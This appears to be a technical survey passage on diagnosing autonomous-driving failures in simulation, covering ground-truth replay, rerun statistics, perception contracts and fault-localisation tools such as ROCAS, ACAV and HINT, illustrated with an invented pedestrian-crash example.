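A team can make about 25 track runs a day, enough to test five scenarios five times each. It learns most from testing dangerous failures that the simulators disagree on and that match none of its recordings.

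## Replaying a failure with ground truth to separate perception from planning

Once a team has good evidence that a collision is real, it has to decide which component to repair. Finding an error in the log is not enough to identify that component, because driving software makes many harmless errors. *MoDitector* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) distorted the output of one component at a time in 100 safe runs of the open-source driving system Pylot. Shifting or resizing the boxes around detected objects by up to 10 percent caused a failure in about 3 percent of runs, while distortions of up to 50 percent caused a failure in about 19 percent.

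Logs are also hard to follow because each component may run hundreds or thousands of times in one scenario, as Shaw, Pennada and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems*.

In ground-truth replay, the tester reruns the failed scenario with the simulator's ground truth in place of one component's output. If the crash no longer happens, it depended on that component's errors. Wan, Huai and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into an automatic procedure in *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing*.

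The motivating example is the 2018 Uber crash. The system may have mispredicted the pedestrian's path because the prediction component was at fault, or because perception kept changing her classification, which erased the record of her earlier movements. Even with a correct prediction, planning might have failed to handle a jaywalker. Each possibility is a what-if question that a rerun could answer.

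### Replacing messages instead of deleting them

Wan and colleagues replace a suspicious message between components, such as a list of detected objects, with the one that the component should have sent, and then rerun the scenario. Delta debugging would delete the message instead, but the next component needs it as input. Without an object list, the planner might stop working or treat the road as empty, and the rerun would provide no information about the original error.

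| Component | Normal output | Ideal substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Types, positions and speeds of nearby objects | The simulator's own record of those objects |
| Prediction | Expected paths of those objects | The paths set in the scenario file |
| Localization | Estimated position of the car | The car's position in the simulator |
| Control | Steering, throttle and brake commands | The simulator moves the car exactly along the planned path |

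Replacing predictions with true future paths is exact only if the other road users follow a script. In reactive traffic, their paths depend on what the tested car does, so there is no true path to supply in advance. Wang and colleagues take the paths from the recording of the failed run, which works only if the other vehicles move the same way even when the tested car behaves differently.

Replacing the controller with ideal control can also mislead, because ideal control may move the car along a path that no real car could follow. If the planner outputs a path with an impossibly sharp turn, ideal control will follow it, and the rerun will make the failure look like a control fault.

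Planning has no ideal substitute. For the other components, the simulator either stores the right answer or can carry it out, but a planner usually has many acceptable paths to choose from. Wan and colleagues know of no algorithm guaranteed to find the best path within the car's reaction time, and they add that a team with such an algorithm would not need to debug its planner.

### Finding the component, then the message

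Because the algorithm cannot idealize planning, it tests planning by idealizing everything else:

1. Rerun the scenario with ideal perception, prediction, localization and control. If the violation recurs, return planning.
2. Otherwise, rerun it with ideal perception and the real version of everything else. If the violation disappears, return perception.
3. If it recurs, do the same for prediction, then control, then localization, and return the first one whose substitute prevents the violation.
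4. If the result is planning, check each planned path in the original recording and return the first one that would break the requirement.
5. If the result is another component, search for its last message whose correction, together with the correction of all later ones, would have prevented the violation.

If no single substitute prevents the violation, the algorithm returns no component. This case requires the methods for joint causes in the next section.

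Unlike the text, the published pseudocode idealizes only prediction, localization and control in the first step. That version could go wrong at traffic lights. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo's planner receives the state of the lights directly from perception. If perception misread a red light, the error would remain in the rerun and the algorithm would attribute the violation to planning. A tester should therefore idealize perception in this step too.

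The order of the components also matters, because perception comes before prediction. Wan and colleagues generate the ideal predictions from the scenario file, so these can include a pedestrian whom the car's perception missed. Ideal prediction may then prevent a crash that a perception error caused. Ideal perception is less likely to prevent a crash that a prediction error caused, because a faulty prediction component can still go wrong with a perfect object list.

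The last step narrows the result from a component to a single message. Apollo's components each send at least ten messages per second, or 600 or more in a one-minute test. The algorithm uses binary search, first rerunning the scenario with the ideal substitute switched on from the middle of the run onward. If this prevents the violation, it tries a later starting point, and if not, an earlier one. Each rerun halves the remaining range, so 1,200 messages take about 11 reruns.

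In perception, the algorithm looks for the last moment at which a correct detection would still have helped, because a detector may miss a distant pedestrian without consequence. In planning, it looks for the first time the planner chose a path that broke the requirement, because once the car has got too close, there may be no safe path left to choose.

Binary search assumes that correcting perception earlier is never worse than correcting it later. This is usually plausible, but a car with perfect perception from the start might change lanes early and meet the pedestrian at a worse moment.

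### Matching one run to another

The binary search needs to switch to the substitute at the same point in every rerun. Wan and colleagues identify that point by the car's position, speed and acceleration rather than by message number, because the components' timing varies slightly between runs and message 300 may come when the car is in a different place. They divide the range of each quantity into intervals of a chosen size and group messages that fall in the same intervals into one state. With position intervals of 0.2 meters, for example, messages sent at (3, 1) and (3.1, 1.05) belong to the same state if the car's speed and acceleration are also the same.

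Position alone would not be enough. A car passing a given point at 5 meters per second can stop much sooner than one passing it at 15, and a car that is already braking can stop sooner than one that is accelerating.

However, the state describes only the tested car. If the car reaches the same position half a second later in the rerun, a pedestrian walking at 1.5 meters per second will be 0.75 meters farther along. The two messages then have the same state but describe different scenes. Adding the pedestrian's position to the state would fix this but leave fewer matching messages.

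### An invented pedestrian crash

A car drives at 12 m/s toward a pedestrian in dark clothes who is standing in its lane 60 meters ahead. Perception sends an object list every 0.1 seconds, so the car travels 1.2 meters between lists. The planner brakes at 8 m/s² as soon as a list contains a pedestrian in the lane within 15 meters. Ignoring delays, the car takes 9 meters to stop.

The detector leaves the pedestrian out of the first 46 lists and includes them in list 47, when they are 4.8 meters away. The car hits them at 8.2 meters per second. To show what each substitute does, the table includes reruns that the algorithm would skip. In all of them, the checker reads the true positions from the simulator.

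| Ideal substitutes | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | Hits the pedestrian at 8.2 m/s | The crash recurs |
| Everything except planning | Stops 5.4 m short | Planning is ruled out |
| Perception only | Stops 5.4 m short | Perception, and the algorithm moves on to the messages |
| Prediction only | Stops 5.4 m short | Skipped (would wrongly suggest prediction) |
| Control only | Hits the pedestrian at 8.2 m/s | Skipped |
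| Localization only | Hits the pedestrian at 8.2 m/s | Skipped |

The original run contains 51 object lists. The binary search finds the last useful correction in six reruns:

| Ideal perception from | Distance to pedestrian at that point | Outcome | Next starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| List 26 | 30.0 m | Stops 5.4 m short | Later |
| List 38 | 15.6 m | Stops 5.4 m short | Later |
| List 44 | 8.4 m | Hits the pedestrian at 3.1 m/s | Earlier |
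| List 41 | 12.0 m | Stops 3.0 m short | Later |
| List 42 | 10.8 m | Stops 1.8 m short | Later |
| List 43 | 9.6 m | Stops 0.6 m short | Search ends |

The algorithm returns list 43, the last chance to prevent the crash, but the detector had already missed the pedestrian in 42 earlier lists. The reruns also don't show that correcting list 43 alone would have prevented the crash, because the planner might release the brakes if the pedestrian were missing again from list 44. Engineers who want to retrain the detector should therefore look at the whole series of missed detections.

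The checker has to use the true state throughout. If it read the car's object list instead, replacing the car's perception would also change the checker's input. Such a checker might report a collision with the painted figure. In the rerun, ideal perception would take the figure off the list, the checker would pass the run, and the algorithm would attribute to perception a collision that never happened.

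### Tests on real bugs and injected faults

Wan and colleagues tested their tool on Apollo 7.0 with the LGSVL simulator. To find real bugs, they searched 9,711 code changes that Apollo's developers had accepted and reconstructed six driving violations. They added two more from PlanFuzz, an earlier tool that looks for planning flaws. They also injected faults into each component to cause five types of collision: with pedestrians, vehicles ahead, parked vehicles, roadside structures, and static objects such as traffic cones.

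| Faulty component | Cases | Correct component | Correct message | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning, real bugs | 7 | 100% | 100% | 2.2–3.8 |
| Perception, real bug | 1 | 100% | 100% | 17.2 |
| Perception, injected | At least 18 | 100% | 100% | 17.2 on average |
| Prediction, injected | 5 | 100% | 100% | 15.1 on average |
| Planning, injected | 11 | 100% | 100% | 2.7 on average |
| Control, injected | 5 | 100% | 80% | 20.3 on average |
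| Localization, injected | 1 | 100% | 100% | 19.6 |

Planning faults take the least time because the first rerun identifies them and the tool then only has to check recorded paths. The other faults require a binary search, which takes up to about 20 minutes. An experienced team member often needed half a day or a full day to understand a single recording.

The 80 percent for control means that the tool identified the wrong message for one of five faults. That message was less than a second away from a faulty one. Wan and colleagues suspect that the car never returned to some of its original states in the reruns, so the tool had to use the most similar state it could find.

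The perfect score on real bugs is weak evidence that the tool can separate perception from planning. Only one of the eight bugs was in perception, so a tool that always answered "planning" would have been right seven times. The bugs came from a search of code changes, which may explain the imbalance. Such a search finds mistakes in code, but developers often correct a neural network's errors by retraining it. The one perception bug may therefore be unlike a detector's failure to recognize a pedestrian in dark clothes.

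The injected faults, which include missed objects and wrong distances, test perception more thoroughly. But each fault affects a single component, as the algorithm assumes, and Wan and colleagues designed the faults to cause a collision. The message score is also lenient, because it counts any message the fault affected as correct. In the invented crash, any of the first 46 lists would meet that standard, although list 43 was the last chance to stop.

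Wan, Huai and colleagues (2024) describe in *Demo* a case in which two obstacles beside the lane made Apollo stop and never continue. The car still failed to move on after they had idealized everything except planning, so they compared the code the planner executed here with the code it executed in a similar case without a violation. This narrowed the search for the fault from about 400,000 lines to 53, which included the check for whether the car had enough room to pass.

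### What a verdict establishes

If ideal perception prevents a crash, the crash depended on perception errors, but those errors may have been within what the car's design allows. Suppose the detector in the invented crash had found the pedestrian at 8.4 meters, and its written requirement was to detect pedestrians by 8 meters. The car would still have hit the pedestrian at 3.1 meters per second, and ideal perception would still have prevented the crash. The algorithm would return "perception" even though the detector had met its requirement. The fault would be either a requirement that is too weak for a car that takes 9 meters to stop or a planner that drives too fast for the detector's range.

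To separate these cases, the tester can compare the recorded errors with the requirement. The tester can also do another rerun with the worst perception the requirement permits, here by adding the pedestrian to the list at exactly 8 meters. If the car still crashes, a detector that meets the requirement isn't enough to make the car safe.

Ground truth may also include objects that no sensor could detect. If the simulator's list includes a pedestrian hidden behind a parked truck, the car will brake for that pedestrian in the replay. The algorithm then classifies the failure as a perception failure, even though no improvement to the detector would have prevented it. The ground-truth substitute should therefore include only objects within sensor range and at least partly visible.

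A planning verdict is less specific because it covers everything the substitutes do not correct. If a pedestrian steps out 5 meters in front of a car that needs 9 meters to stop, the crash will recur even with perfect information, and the algorithm will return "planning." The same happens if the requirement is unreasonable or the simulator has a defect. Running a second planner on the same ideal inputs can help, because the crash was avoidable if that planner avoids it. If it also crashes, the test is inconclusive.

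A planning verdict also doesn't show that perception worked. Suppose the planner in the invented crash braked only for pedestrians within 8 meters. With everything else ideal, it would start braking at 7.2 meters and hit the pedestrian at 5.4 meters per second. The algorithm would return "planning" without testing perception, even though the detector had missed the pedestrian until 4.8 meters.

### How many repeats settle a verdict

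All of these verdicts assume that a rerun differs from the original only because of the substitute. That assumption can be unsafe. Huai and colleagues reran 658 simulated Apollo collisions nine times each. In each round, between 86 and 91 percent recurred, but only 72 percent recurred in all nine. In one scenario, the car sometimes cut in front of a vehicle waiting at a red light and hit it, but avoided the collision in 16 of 20 runs.

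The experiments used Apollo's built-in simulator, SimControl, which moves the car along its planned path without a realistic control component. The outcomes still varied. The planner always gave the same output for the same input, but message timing affected the input it received each time it ran.

Such variation can easily reverse a verdict. Suppose a planning fault causes a crash in one run out of five, whatever the other components do. The first rerun, with everything except planning ideal, has an 80 percent chance of ending safely, and a safe ending would rule out planning. The next rerun, with ideal perception, has the same chance of ending safely. With one rerun per step, the algorithm would therefore wrongly identify perception as the cause 64 percent of the time.

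Repeating the first step reduces this risk. If the crash normally occurs in a fraction r of runs, the chance that k reruns all end safely by luck is (1 − r)^k. The table gives the number of safe reruns needed to bring that chance to 5 percent or less.

| Normal crash rate | Safe reruns needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2 |
| 80% | 2 |
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |

The tester first has to estimate the crash rate by rerunning the unmodified system, again leaving out the run that the falsifier reported.

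A substitute may also make a crash less frequent without preventing it altogether. The tester then has to compare crash rates with and without the substitute. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the substitute has no effect:

| Crashes with real perception | Crashes with ideal perception | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 100% |
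| 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 10% |
| 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 3% |
| 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 21% |
| 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 2% |

By this measure, one rerun of each kind provides no evidence. Four of each are enough if the results are perfectly consistent, and ten of each are enough to detect a drop from 80 to 20 percent.

The binary search is vulnerable too, because one wrong outcome sends it to the wrong part of the run. If each rerun has a 90 percent chance of giving the right outcome, all six steps in the invented crash will be right only 53 percent of the time. Running each step five times and taking the majority raises this to 95 percent but takes 30 simulations. Wan and colleagues suggest repeating runs and combining the results but left this for future work, so their times of up to 20 minutes don't include repeats.

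Another option is to test the planner outside the simulation. Huai and colleagues reconstruct the planner's inputs from the recorded messages and run the planner on them again. This reproduced about 225,000 of 231,000 planned paths exactly, while rerunning the whole scenario reproduced only about 1,100 on average. Rerunning only the planner also reproduced the faulty path in all 658 collisions.

A tester could extend this method by running the planner on the recorded objects and then on the true ones. If the planned path changes, the change is due to the perception error rather than random timing. But the car doesn't move in such a test, so only a closed-loop rerun can show whether the new path would have prevented the crash.

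Under the method's own rule for assigning fault, the planner is faulty if the car followed a planned path that led to the collision. In the invented crash, the planner would be at fault even though the pedestrian was missing from its object list, so the rule would not separate perception from planning.

### Later uses and current simulators

In 2025, Wang and colleagues used ground-truth replay to check a faster way of assigning fault. Their tool searches for collisions in which only one component makes a significant error during the last half second. They then used Pylot and the CARLA simulator to rerun these collisions with a substitute for that component.

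| Component with the error | Substitute | Collisions prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | True object boxes from the simulator | 89.2% |
| Prediction | Recorded paths of the other vehicles | 89.3% |
| Planning | Immediate braking | 100% |
| Control | Immediate braking | 100% |

The results for perception and prediction support most of the tool's verdicts. Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to later components that made unsafe decisions despite the correction. Some corrections may also have come too late, since a car traveling at 12 meters per second covers 6 meters in half a second.

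The 100 percent for planning is much weaker evidence, because immediate braking can prevent a crash whatever its cause. In the invented crash, braking at any point up to list 43 would have saved the pedestrian, even though the planner had done nothing wrong. Emergency braking can show that a crash was avoidable, but it is not an ideal substitute for planning.

More recent work relies less on reruns. In *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) say that *ADSDx* (2025), an accident-diagnosis tool with publicly released code, relies on repeated simulation and ground-truth substitution. Their own tool avoids this by having language models analyze the recording. They tested it on Apollo 9.0 with CARLA, running each case at least three times, but left out perception faults because they lacked reproducible examples with reliable labels. Their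 results therefore cannot show how well the tool would separate perception faults from planning faults.

A team using the original procedure today must rebuild part of it, because LGSVL's developers discontinued the simulator in 2022. CARLA can supply true object boxes for ideal perception, and Apollo's SimControl can stand in for control. The team still has to connect the two and generate the true future paths for prediction.

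CARLA also has a synchronous mode, in which the simulator waits for the driving software at each step. Wang and colleagues used it to reduce random variation between runs. But if simulated time stops while the network processes an image, a crash caused by slow perception may not recur, so the tester should check that the original failure still occurs in this mode before replacing any component.

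## Handling failures with more than one cause or no clear component boundary

Ground-truth replay assigns a crash to perception whenever correct object lists would have prevented it, even if the perception error was small and the planner left too little margin for it. Suppose the car in the invented pedestrian crash drives at 12 m/s and needs 9 meters to stop. Its planner starts braking when the pedestrian appears to be 9.5 meters away. The detector reports the pedestrian in every frame but overestimates the distance by 0.8 meters, so the car starts braking at a true distance of 8.7 meters and hits the pedestrian at 2.2 m/s. The table also includes a more cautious planner that starts braking at 11 meters.

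| | Planner brakes at 9.5 m | Planner brakes at 11 m |
|---|---|---|
| Original perception | Hits the pedestrian at 2.2 m/s | Stops 1.2 m short |
| Ideal perception | Stops 0.5 m short | Stops 2.0 m short |

Either change prevents the crash. The algorithm of Wan and colleagues would return "perception" and send every failure of this kind to the perception team. Which component is at fault depends on how large an error the planner was supposed to tolerate. The planner needs repair if the agreed tolerance was 1 meter, and the detector does if it was half a meter.

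In other crashes, no single correction is enough to prevent the collision. Suppose the planner brakes for pedestrians within 15 meters, as in the original example, but the detector first reports the pedestrian at 8.4 meters and the controller applies only half the braking that the planner requests. The car still hits the pedestrian at 5.4 m/s with ideal perception alone, and at 3.1 m/s with ideal control alone. With both, it stops 5.4 meters short of the pedestrian. The replay algorithm returns no component in this case.

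A tester can find such combinations by starting from the safe rerun in which everything except planning is ideal, then restoring the real components one at a time. If the crash returns, the tester puts the ideal substitute back before restoring the next component. After four reruns (more if the outcomes vary), the remaining substitutes form a set in which every correction is necessary. The result can depend on the order. If correcting either of two components would be enough, the procedure identifies whichever one the tester restored later, so it is worth repeating in the reverse order.

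### Writing an error tolerance into a contract

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) notes that machine-learning modules come without specifications, which makes systems that use them hard to analyze. It uses perception contracts in place of the missing specifications. Each contract is specific to one closed-loop system and one set of safe states that the controller can keep the system within. For each situation, the contract gives a range of perception outputs. The module conforms to the contract if this range includes everything it actually outputs, at least in some part of the environment. If the system stays safe for every output in the range, it is also safe with the real module wherever the module conforms.

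For the braking car, a contract could say that the reported distance to a pedestrian in the lane never exceeds the true distance by more than ε. A planner that starts braking at a reported distance b then stops in time if

b − ε ≥ v² / 2a

where v is the speed and a the deceleration. At 12 m/s and 8 m/s², the right side is 9 meters. The planner that brakes at 9.5 meters therefore tolerates an error of 0.5 meters, and the one that brakes at 11 meters tolerates 2 meters.

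This bound does not cover missed detections. The contract could add that a pedestrian never disappears from the object list for more than 0.3 seconds, during which the car travels 3.6 meters. Both errors can happen together, so with ε at 0.5 meters the planner has to start braking at a reported distance of at least 9 + 0.5 + 3.6 = 13.1 meters. The extra margin also makes the car brake for phantoms that would have vanished before it came within 9.5 meters.

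Researchers have built contracts from data for lane keeping and automated landing and used them to prove, for example, that a car stays in its lane. Such a proof is only as strong as the evidence that perception conforms to the contract. Thousands of daylight images that fit a contract are little evidence that it holds for dark clothes at night, a case that a falsifier may well reach. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) describes a related analysis of automated landing that computes the range of perception errors the system can tolerate and then finds states in which the errors exceed that range. A falsifier could start its search from these states.

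The planner can also use an error estimate while it drives. In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) trained a model that takes the perceived value and returns a set that contains the true value with high probability. A quadcopter whose controller used this set landed safely on its pad despite perception errors, while a baseline controller without it failed. In the braking example, a planner could brake for the nearest distance in the set. An undetected pedestrian would still need separate protection, because the model would have no perceived value as input.

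### Planners that fail under plausible errors

The two-by-two case matters because planners can fail without gross perception errors. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* searched for perception errors that cause a collision while keeping scores on standard perception metrics as good as possible. It tested two planners in five CARLA scenarios. One planner follows a path and adjusts its speed to the vehicle ahead, and the other computes its path by optimization.

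The search begins by deleting one vehicle at a time from the planner's input to see which deletions cause a collision. For each of those vehicles, it finds the shortest period of invisibility that still causes a collision. It then restores some of the missing detections at random, adds small errors in position and orientation, and keeps a change if the car still crashes and the perception score rises. The table gives the results for a version of the score that penalizes long gaps in detection, where 1 is a perfect score.

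| Scenario | Detections missing at first | Detections missing after refinement | Average position error (m) | Perception score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a vehicle | 37% | 13% | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Following a vehicle that overtakes | 10% | 5% | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| Overtaking | 18% | 0.6% | 0.21 | 0.97 |
| Right turn | 9% | 0.7% | 0.14 | 0.98 |
| Left turn | 13% | 0.3% | 0.12 | 0.97 |

In the left turn, the refined attack removed one of 384 detections. Most of the attacks scored above the 99th percentile of a modern detector's results on real recordings. The averages understate the errors that mattered because the search concentrated them in moments when the car was close to another vehicle. A requirement such as "perception score of at least 0.95" would be a poor contract because four of these five crashes satisfy it.

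The study does not show that such crashes are frequent. Its planners had been tuned until 100 random samples of typical errors in each scenario caused no collision, which is compatible with a collision rate of up to about 3 percent. When the successful attacks were changed slightly at random, most of the crashes soon disappeared, although the perception scores stayed high. Random errors would thus seldom produce any particular dangerous pattern, but the total chance of producing any of them remains unknown.

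*EMPERROR* uses a more realistic generative model of errors, which imitates three camera-based detectors, including their phantom and duplicate detections. To keep the errors plausible, the search for collisions kept each of the model's internal variables within one, two or three standard deviations of its typical value. The table shows how often a learned planner's three-second path collided with something in recorded nuScenes scenes.

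| Imitated detector | Typical errors | Within 1 standard deviation | Within 2 | Within 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 3.56% | 4.27% | 5.09% | 5.88% |
| BEVFormer | 3.36% | 4.47% | 5.27% | 6.20% |
| StreamPETR | 3.58% | 4.77% | 5.35% | 6.28% |

BEVFormer had the largest relative increase, at 85 percent. For DETR3D, the one detector for which *EMPERROR* reports this comparison, the errors in the successful attacks were no larger overall than the detector's real errors on the same recordings. The attacks succeeded because of how the errors were arranged, which, for example, made the car accelerate or brake suddenly in stationary traffic.

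In about 94 percent of scenes, however, even the widest search found no collision. The test also used a simple planner built for the study and evaluated a single planned path in a recorded scene. A real car plans again a fraction of a second later, usually with different errors, so some of these collisions would never happen. The two studies show that ordinary-looking errors can make a planner fail, but a team needs closed-loop runs of its own system to learn how often they do.

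### Why the single-cause assumption fails under search

Many diagnostic methods assume one fault at a time. Han, Taheri and colleagues (2025) state this assumption formally in *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems*. Their method predicts how a robot's perception tests would turn out under each possible fault, compares the predictions with the actual results and updates the probability of each fault. It can also choose movements that make the faults easier to tell apart. But if two faults are present, none of its hypotheses is correct. Adding a hypothesis for every pair of faults would help, but ten possible faults already form 45 pairs.

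One defense of the assumption is that two independent faults rarely coincide. If each occurs in 1 percent of runs, both occur in only one run in 10,000. This argument is good when the system is fragile, meaning that either fault alone causes a crash. In that case 1.99 percent of runs crash, and only about one crash in 200 involves both faults.

Suppose, by contrast, that a system tolerates each fault alone and crashes only when both are present, apart from rare severe faults that cause 20 crashes in a million runs. Coincidences cause another 100 crashes in those runs, so five out of six crashes have two causes. Coincidences can therefore be rare among all runs but still account for most of the crashes, which are the only runs a falsifier reports.

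A guided search makes coincidences even more common. An evolutionary falsifier may keep one scenario because poor light causes detector errors and another because a narrow gap leaves the planner little margin. Both have low robustness, so the falsifier selects both as parents, and crossover can produce a child with both the poor light and the narrow gap. The attacks on motion planners worked similarly, by placing errors when the planner was least able to tolerate them.

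Real faults are also not always independent. Rain can degrade a camera image and lengthen the braking distance at the same time. One component's error can also expose another's weakness, as in the 2018 Uber crash. According to the accident report that Wan and colleagues summarize, the system classified the pedestrian as a static object 1.5 seconds before the collision and planned a path around her. The path might have avoided a static object, but she was walking into it.

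### Three alternatives to ground-truth replay

Some newer tools can point to more than one contributing factor or avoid ideal substitutes altogether. Feng, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *ROCAS*, change both the scene and the software's settings. In one of their examples, a driving system called LAV stops in the middle of a roundabout, where another car could hit it from behind. The tool, also called ROCAS, diagnoses the stop in four steps:

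1. Replay the accident in a simulator.
2. Search for the smallest change to the scene that prevents it. Removing a red truck ahead of the car is enough.
3. Compare the messages between modules in the accident and the safe run, and find the module whose output deviates first. Here it is perception.
4. Restore the original scene and search for the smallest change to that module's settings that prevents the accident.

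The last step found a braking threshold that made the software stop the car whenever the network's braking probability exceeded 0.1. The truck looked slightly like a red light, so the network gave a probability of about 0.2. A higher threshold let the car continue. ROCAS accepts a change of settings only if the car drives almost as before until shortly before the accident. Otherwise, a setting that kept the car parked would count as a solution.

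The example has the same structure as the two-by-two table, with a small perception error on one side and a low tolerance for error on the other. A setting that prevents the accident is not necessarily the right repair. In another case, LAV stopped for a traffic light that applied to a different road, and ROCAS raised the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. With that setting, the car might drive through a real red light that the network recognizes with a probability of 0.8. Feng and colleagues ran 200 regression tests and found that more missions succeeded with the new settings than with the old ones. But the tests were slight alterations of the original runs, so they are a weak check for other kinds of danger.

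*ACAV* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) works from recordings alone, without reruns. It first cuts the parts of a recording unrelated to the accident. For each remaining critical moment, it graphs the car's planned progress along its path over time. On the graph, it marks the stretches that other vehicles will occupy, both as the car predicted them and as the vehicles actually moved later in the recording. If the plan avoids the predicted stretches but crosses an actual one, the prediction was wrong. If the prediction was right and the plan still crosses an occupied stretch, the plan was at fault. The remaining event types cover vehicles that the car wrongly ignored, unsafe decisions such as overtaking at a junction, and skidding.

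ACAV found at least one such event in 103 of 110 Apollo accidents. The counts for each type of event add up to 264, or about 2.6 types for each of those accidents. Skidding accounts for 103 of the 264, because every accident happened in rain or snow. This suggests that several things commonly go wrong together, but ACAV never tests whether an accident would have happened without a given event, so it doesn't show that the event was a cause.

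Sun and colleagues also injected one fault at a time into Apollo and collected 1,206 accidents. ACAV treats the event that lasts much longer than the others as the main cause, and this matched the injected fault in 1,064 accidents, or 88 percent. In 105 of the 142 misses, ACAV had found several interrelated events. The method is therefore weakest on accidents with more than one possible cause, even when only one fault was injected.

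Zheng and colleagues' tool, HINT, traces failures down to the source code. It uses language models to propose which module failed, check each proposal against the recording, and try to separate the original fault from the errors it caused. It then uses the design documents to infer what each relevant part of that module should do, separately uses the code to infer what each part does, and ranks the mismatches.

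HINT ranked the faulty class (a unit of code) among its top five suggestions for seven of nine real Apollo bugs, and first for four of them. Claude Code, a general coding agent, ranked it in the top five for five bugs. With so few bugs, the 95 percent confidence interval for HINT's top-five rate is 45 to 94 percent, and its lead over Claude Code could be due to chance. On 63 injected faults, HINT's top five included the faulty class 67 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for Claude Code, or 56 percent when Claude Code also had HINT's diagnostic scripts.

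| Tool | Input | Output | Accuracy | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROCAS | An accident that a simulator can replay, and adjustable settings | The object that triggered the accident, a module and a setting | Found the setting for 10 of 12 accident types | Faults that no setting controls, such as a missing feature |
| ACAV | Recorded messages between modules | Up to five types of event, with times | 88% of injected faults | No event type for perception errors |
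| HINT | Recording, scenario, design documents and source code | A module and a ranked list of suspicious code | Right class in the top five for 7 of 9 real bugs | Not tested on perception faults, assumes one dominant faulty module |

The 144 accidents for ROCAS fall into 12 types, but three types account for 116 of them, so the result is based on less variety than the total suggests.

None of these tools can replace ground-truth replay for separating a detector's errors from a planner's. ROCAS can identify perception as the module that deviated first, but it then looks for a setting, and there may be no setting that makes a network recognize a pedestrian in dark clothes. ACAV takes the other vehicles' movements from the recording, so a pedestrian who never appeared in the recorded object lists would be missing from its graph. HINT looks for mismatches between code and design, but a network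 can fail even when all the code around it is correct. The tools are more useful after replay has pointed to planning or prediction, because they can then narrow the search to an event, a setting or a piece of code.

### Driving models without an object list

An end-to-end driving model is a network, or several networks trained together, that turns camera images into a planned path. Some of these models also output a list of detected objects, but the planning part may use internal numerical features instead of that list. Replacing the list with ground truth might then have no effect on the planned path. A tester can still ask what in the scene the failure depended on.

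The most direct method is to edit the scene and run it again. Feng and colleagues note that for end-to-end models, ROCAS can identify only the triggering object, because there are no separate modules to compare. Deleting the pedestrian in dark clothes removes the collision whatever caused it, so it is more informative to change only the clothes to light ones. The car still has to brake, and if it now stops, the collision depended on the pedestrian's appearance.

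Even this result does not show whether the model failed to register the dark figure or registered it and gave it too little weight. The tester can also try a second edit that keeps the figure dark but places it 10 meters farther away when it first becomes visible. If each edit prevents the collision on its own, the failure again has two contributing causes, poor visibility and too little time. Scene edits need the same repeated runs as ground-truth replay, plus a control, such as changing the clothes of a bystander far from the road. If the control prevents the collision just as often, the original edit shows only that the outcome is unstable.

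An attribution map shows which parts of the camera images a model's output depends on. In *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) divide six camera images into small regions and search for regions that reproduce the planned path when kept and change it when hidden. They then measure how concentrated the important regions are across all six images, within each image and between cameras.

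In tests on recorded nuScenes scenes with three end-to-end models, these measures gave a randomly chosen plan that led to a collision a higher risk score than a randomly chosen safe plan 77 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. The result held on scenes left out of the fitting. Scores based only on the number and arrangement of objects in the scene reached 55 to 64 percent, so the maps added information. With a different attribution method, the 77 percent figure fell to 67 percent.

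These scores can help a tester decide which runs to inspect, but they do not identify the cause of a failure. If the map gives no weight to the pedestrian in dark clothes, the model probably made little use of that part of the image. A region that receives weight may be misleading, because hiding it creates an artificial image, and the path may change in response to the blank patch. A tester can check whether the region affects the path by editing the scene realistically and running it in closed loop. Yang and colleagues did not run such a test, since all their plans came from fixed recordings.

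Vision-language models can explain failures in words. In *CorrectAD*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had experts describe the causes of a sample of failures and grouped the descriptions into categories. Given a video of a new failure, with the driving model's detections, predictions and planned path drawn on it, a vision-language model picks one or more categories and writes a detailed description. The system uses this description to request similar training scenes from a video generator.

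After retraining, the driving models avoided 62.5 percent of the failures on nuScenes and 49.8 percent on a private dataset. These results don't prove that the explanations were right, because extra scenes resembling a failure could help even if the stated cause was wrong. A fair test would retrain a second copy of the model on the same number of scenes, generated using explanations shuffled between failures. If the second copy improves just as much, the explanations did not contribute to the improvement.

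A team can also check the explanations without retraining. Experts who haven't seen the model's answers can label a random sample of new failures to measure how often they agree with the model, although people may also be wrong about a network's reasons. Editing the scene provides stronger evidence. If the network overlooked a pedestrian because of dark clothes, lighter clothes should prevent the collision in most reruns. A team should treat an explanation as a hypothesis until a scene edit confirms it, given how often vision-language models misjudged recordings in the tests described earlier.

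## Checking for hazards the search missed

Ground-truth replay and its alternatives start from a reported failure, so they miss any hazard the falsifier didn't report. A hazard goes unreported if the checker passes a dangerous run or the search never tries the dangerous scenario. Rescoring the recorded runs with the true state can expose the checker's mistakes, but not hazards in scenarios the falsifier never simulated.

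### How a hazard goes unreported

A checker that uses the car's own perception network will not flag a collision with an object that the network missed, and a separate network will miss some objects too. Checkers can also miss violations that occur between measurements. FalCAuN, one of the tools in the 2026 falsification competition, converts each signal into a series of separate values, so according to Khandait and colleagues it overlooks what happens between them. In the competition, this produced counterexamples that the organizers' validator did not confirm, but it could also hide a brief violation.

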